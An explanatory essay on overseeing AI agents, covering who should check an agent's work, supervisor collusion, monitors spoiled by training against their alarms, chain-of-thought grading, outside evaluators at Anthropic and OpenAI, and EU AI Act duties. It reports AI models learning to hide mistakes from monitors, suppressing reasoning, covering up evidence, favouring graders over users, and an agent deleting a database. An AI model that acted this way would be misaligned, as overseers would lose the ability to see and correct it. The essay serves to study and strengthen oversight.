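A role could go to a second copy of the agent's model, another model, fixed software, the user, the deploying organisation, the developer or an outside auditor. Here the controller is the user, the rest of the wholesaler's staff and directors are the deploying organisation, and the developer is the company that supplies the model.

The controller knows what she wanted, the firm has the bank records and contracts, and the developer has seen how the same model fails for other customers. An auditor knows only what the others show it.

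Who is competent to check an agent's work depends on the question. A program can compare three amounts without error but can't determine whether a letter will offend a supplier. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose monitor flags an agent's decision about a new client. The reviewer has to decide whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking as well as skill at sorting alerts.

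Incentives differ too. The firm loses the €4,800, so it wants to catch the forgery. The developer doesn't want its agent to lose customers' money, but it may lose sales if its monitor interrupts customers too often. An auditor may want another contract. Training can give a model a similar bias. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which models favoured graders' preferences over users' instructions more as training progressed.

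Only the firm can withdraw the agent's access to the bank, and only the developer can withdraw the model from every customer. An auditor can usually only report. A copy of the agent's own model is the least independent checker, as it tends to favour its own work. Another company's model still makes many of the same errors.

| Holder | Evaluator | Supervisor | Peer | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
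| Same model | Weak, because it favours its own work | Weak, because what fools the agent may fool it too | Usable if it holds different records | No, because a failed agent shouldn't control its own recovery |
| Another model | Fair with a detailed checklist, but it shares many errors | Good at reading long logs, once tested on this agent | Better, because its mistakes may differ as well as its records | Can plan a repair, but shouldn't hold the checkpoints |
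| Fixed software | Best where a rule can state the right answer | Best for limits and holds, but it misses patterns nobody coded | No, because it has no task of its own | Best at saving and restoring, because it works the same way every time |
| User | Best judge of what she wanted, but she can't read everything | Good for a few exceptions, but she sleeps | No, because she has authority over the agent | Should decide when to restore, because she knows what work would be lost |
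| Deploying organisation | Good, because it bears the loss and has the bank records | Good, because it can cut off access | No, but it decides which records each agent holds | Should own the checkpoints and the credentials for them |
| Developer | Knows the model but not the contracts | Good for misbehaviour that many customers see | No, because it has no agent with a task in the system | Can restore an older model, but not the ledger |
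| Outside auditor | Good for judging the standard and the other checkers | Poor, because it arrives after the payment | No, because it works outside the system | Can test a restore, but shouldn't run the firm's systems |

The same party can hold some roles together. For example, the controller can both pause the agent and decide whether to restore a checkpoint, because the two decisions need the same knowledge and neither is a check on the other. The agent should hold none of the roles that check its own work, and its credentials shouldn't give it access to the stop control. The arguments below support further separations, some more strongly than others.

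### Supervisors who side with those they watch

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) asked what happens when a supervisor and the person he supervises can secretly trade favours. An owner employs a worker to make parts and an engineer to inspect a sample of them. The owner can see that parts arrive but not whether they are faulty. If he can also see every payment among the three, he can pay the engineer a fixed salary, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie, and reduce the worker's pay for each fault the engineer reports.

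Suppose a bad report costs the worker €100. He would pay the engineer up to €100 to leave the fault out, and an engineer on a fixed salary gains by accepting. A bonus for each reported fault doesn't solve this, because it would have to exceed €100 to outbid the worker, and the pair would then profit from making faulty parts. In this extreme case, the reports are worthless and the owner might as well not employ the engineer.

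The argument depends on a supervisor who can hide what he sees, a subordinate who loses from an honest report, and a favour that the owner can't observe. Tirole expected most such favours to be non-monetary. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting office and the French tobacco monopoly, where foremen mostly sided with their employees.

A model has no use for €100, so the argument applies more directly to people and companies. The controller with the bonus gets a hidden favour whenever the agent clears an item she would otherwise have to investigate. An outside evaluator may depend on the goodwill of the company it evaluates. METR takes no payment for this work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the need for good working relationships affected which redactions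 METR contested, and that METR sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim. Few auditors would admit as much. The admission is direct evidence that dependence can affect what a careful evaluator publishes, though it doesn't show that METR reached a false conclusion.

Tirole concluded from his model that long relationships make secret bargains easier to sustain, which may explain why organisations use consultants and move civil servants between posts. He also concluded that organisations rely on fixed rules because a supervisor with no discretion has little to offer in such a bargain. The wholesaler could rotate the person who reviews write-offs and require a phone call for every changed bank account, with no exceptions.

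The best reply comes from Tirole's own exceptions, since the reports are worthless only if the owner has nothing else to go on. If he can later observe something related to quality, he can tie the engineer's pay to it. The wholesaler has bank statements and suppliers who complain, so its supervisor's reports will rarely be its only evidence. Later work also complicates the case for fixed rules. *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) argues that giving middle managers more discretion can prevent collusion with workers, if the collusion harms the organisation and happens where information is unequal. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a supervisor who takes a favour in return for not looking at all, and finds that the owner can ignore this danger when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply.

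So the argument is strongest where only the supervisor sees the work. Where independent records exist, giving someone else access to them may help more than replacing the supervisor.

### Monitors spoiled by training on their alarms

Training an agent to stop setting off a monitor's alarms rewards it for avoiding mistakes, but also for making mistakes that the monitor can't see. A developer that sees the alarms will naturally want to train the agent this way.

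Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 actions and the monitor catches 60. Retraining then eliminates 90% of the kinds of mistakes the monitor caught and 10% of the others. In a worse case, half of the caught mistakes that seem to disappear have only changed into a form the monitor misses.

| Situation | All mistakes | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100 | 60 | 40 |
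| After, if the agent really improves | 42 | 6 | 36 |
| After, if it also learns to hide some mistakes | 69 | 6 | 63 |

The operator sees alarms fall from 60 to 6 in both cases, but in the last row more mistakes go unnoticed than before the retraining. The numbers are invented to illustrate why a falling alarm count from a monitor used in training is poor evidence of improvement.

Written reasoning is especially easy to spoil in this way. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a model's reasoning may reveal things that training rewards it for leaving out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. If graders can also read the reasoning, the model has an incentive to leave those things out there too. OpenAI therefore aims to hide reasoning from the automated graders that score its models in training.

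AI developers have not always kept graders from reading a model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a case in which some of OpenAI's graders read this reasoning (the "CoT", or chain of thought) during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring attempts. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic made the same mistake in 8% of the runs for three of its models. OpenAI discovered its cases when it built a system to detect them.

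OpenAI found that access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the grades, and that a general measure of how well monitors could read the model stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had. The evidence could still miss rare cases. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in 1,000 of the affected runs and the grader marked it down each time, that would be only 15 runs in a million, too few to change the averages. In a very large training process, those runs might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood Research estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind.

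The best reply is that nobody should leave a known fault in place to protect a monitor. The danger also depends on how hard developers train against the monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. OpenAI has since reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra and hasn't established the cause. Keeping graders away from the reasoning may not be enough. Redwood Research points out that rewarding a model's answers can also change its reasoning, and that a new model can inherit the problem by training on an older model's outputs.

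A reasonable compromise is to fix the cause of an alarm, then measure the result with a monitor that nobody used in training. The same applies to a wholesaler that never trains a model. If its controller keeps rewriting the agent's instructions until the log monitor stops raising alarms, she needs another check to find out whether the agent has improved.

### Judging whether the standard was right

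If the person who writes a standard also judges the results, they will probably overlook whatever they left out of the standard. The controller asked for no unmatched items by the 31st, so when she sees none, her instruction appears to have worked. The coding agents in BOBA-Bench had the same problem when they tested their own work.

AI developers also influence the standards that others use to judge them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for its outside assessors, including time for OpenAI to fix problems before the assessors publish. Allowing time to repair a security hole is sensible. But an assessor who follows the list won't notice if OpenAI has left out an area.

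Richard and colleagues separate three jobs that organisations often combine. Testing produces data, and evaluation compares the data with criteria. Someone, usually an authority outside the testing organisation, then decides whether to put the system into use. They weigh the evaluation result against need, cost and schedule, because a system that passes every test can still be the wrong one to use.

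There is still good reason to let the controller write the standard, because she understands the purpose of her instruction better than anyone else, and an outsider might judge it by a purpose of his own. But that doesn't make her the best person to look for gaps in the standard. Before the agent starts, a director could ask her what it might do that would satisfy the instruction and still make her angry. That conversation might take ten minutes, and she would probably think of the write-offs.

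### Checking the checkers

The most direct way to test a checker is to plant known faults. METR lists a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. An earlier three-week test of part of Anthropic's monitoring also found several. Both companies had good reason to look for these weaknesses themselves, so outside testers seem to find some that internal teams miss.

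A good result on planted faults is weaker evidence than it seems. A monitor that misses one forgery in 20 still has a 21% chance of catching 30 planted forgeries in a row. An agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research as saying it is "very difficult" to learn much about other settings from such tests.

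Checking against later outcomes avoids this artificiality. If a supplier complains in May that the wholesaler underpaid it in March, someone can look up which checks passed the payment. But this relies on someone noticing the harm and having a reason to report it. A supplier whom the agent overpaid may keep quiet, and nobody outside the firm will report €300 in sundry expenses. By May, the wholesaler may also have replaced the model or the monitor, so the complaint would only be evidence about the old system.

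Rotating outside reviewers makes collusion harder, but newcomers know less. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days at OpenAI, so they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents whose work they could not fully check. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they acknowledged that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A review should last long enough for people to read the most important material themselves. One reviewer could also stay on when the others change, so that each team doesn't start from nothing.

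Adding another layer above each checker soon stops helping. In a model from a student's unpublished term paper, Xiong finds that a third layer of supervision is never efficient, while adding a second supervisor at the same level as the first always is. The evidence is limited, but the advice is plausible for the wholesaler. A second person who samples the ledger independently would probably find more than a manager who reads the first person's reports.

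All of these methods depend on an accurate record. METR argues that the tools that record agents' behaviour need the same protection as critical security systems, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. The invoice agent should therefore be unable to edit the log that its monitor and auditor read.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs they control for at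 least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The invoice agent probably falls outside both groups, but an agent that decided whether individual customers could have credit would fall into the first.

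The division of duties is sensible, because the developer can build a stop control and the deploying organisation can appoint someone to use it. But the Act doesn't prescribe the structure of checks discussed here. Article 14 specifies how many people are needed in only one case. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work.

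A job title doesn't give the controller the authority that Article 26 requires. Jarmak recommends making people responsible only for what they can control. If the agent pays invoices overnight and the controller can't stop it until morning, the firm should make whoever allowed overnight payments responsible for them. Richard and colleagues would also give every unresolved risk an owner and set conditions under which its acceptance expires. For example, a director could accept the risk of the agent sending unchecked letters to suppliers until 31 March, after which the agent would need new permission to send them.

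### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, which says the evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the pledge.

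Access during training matters because a test of the finished model comes too late for some failures. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Testing the model alone also misses risks that come from a company's procedures, such as monitors that don't cover every use of a model.

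Anthropic began hosting outside evaluators from METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the hidden information.

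OpenAI announced its programme in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of the four projects, a review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main limits |
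|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Lasts four months, with limits on contact with staff |
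| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Lasts six weeks, with pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

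The limits on evaluators talking to OpenAI staff may matter most. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

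Staff may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is right, the dismissals could discourage others from reporting a problem.

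Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement for evaluators and rules out their holding shares in the company they evaluate.

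Anthropic's terms for METR are the closest to the pledge so far, especially METR's right to publish unfavourable findings. But these evaluators can only report what they find, so they can't replace a supervisor who can stop a training run. They also examine only the developer and its models, and won't look at how the wholesaler has connected its agent to the bank.

### Tracing an action to someone who answers for it

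After a harmful action, the people affected need to find out whose agent took it. The PocketOS agent deleted the database with the company founder's token, so if Railway's record identified only the token, the request would have looked like the founder's own. An agent should therefore have its own credentials that can be distinguished from a person's.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents that would make such tracing possible between organisations. Identity binding would link an agent or its actions to a person or company with a legal identity. An agent ID would distinguish each running agent from others and carry information about it. Certification would let others check claims about an agent's behaviour or properties. The paper also proposes channels for reporting incidents and ways to undo agents' actions.

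Suppose the invoice agent falsely tells a supplier's agent that it has cancelled an order. If the invoice agent has an ID bound to the wholesaler, the supplier could contact the wholesaler, report the problem and ask it to pause that agent. Without the ID, the supplier might have only an email address that anyone could have forged.

The firm also needs records of the instruction, the model, the tools, the data and any approval, because an ID doesn't show what happened inside the wholesaler. Several companies may each hold part of the record, so Srikumar and Nguyen recommend a shared format that covers the model, tools and data and protects privacy from the start. These records could expose customers or help a competitor, so the supplier probably shouldn't see all of them.

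Binding also works only if the parties on both sides use it and somebody verifies the identities. A forger could register an agent under a shell company, or steal the credentials of a real one. Even a correct ID wouldn't settle who should pay. If the false notice came from a model fault that the developer knew about, the supplier would still contact the wholesaler. Whether the wholesaler or the developer bears the loss would then depend on the contract between them or a court's ruling.
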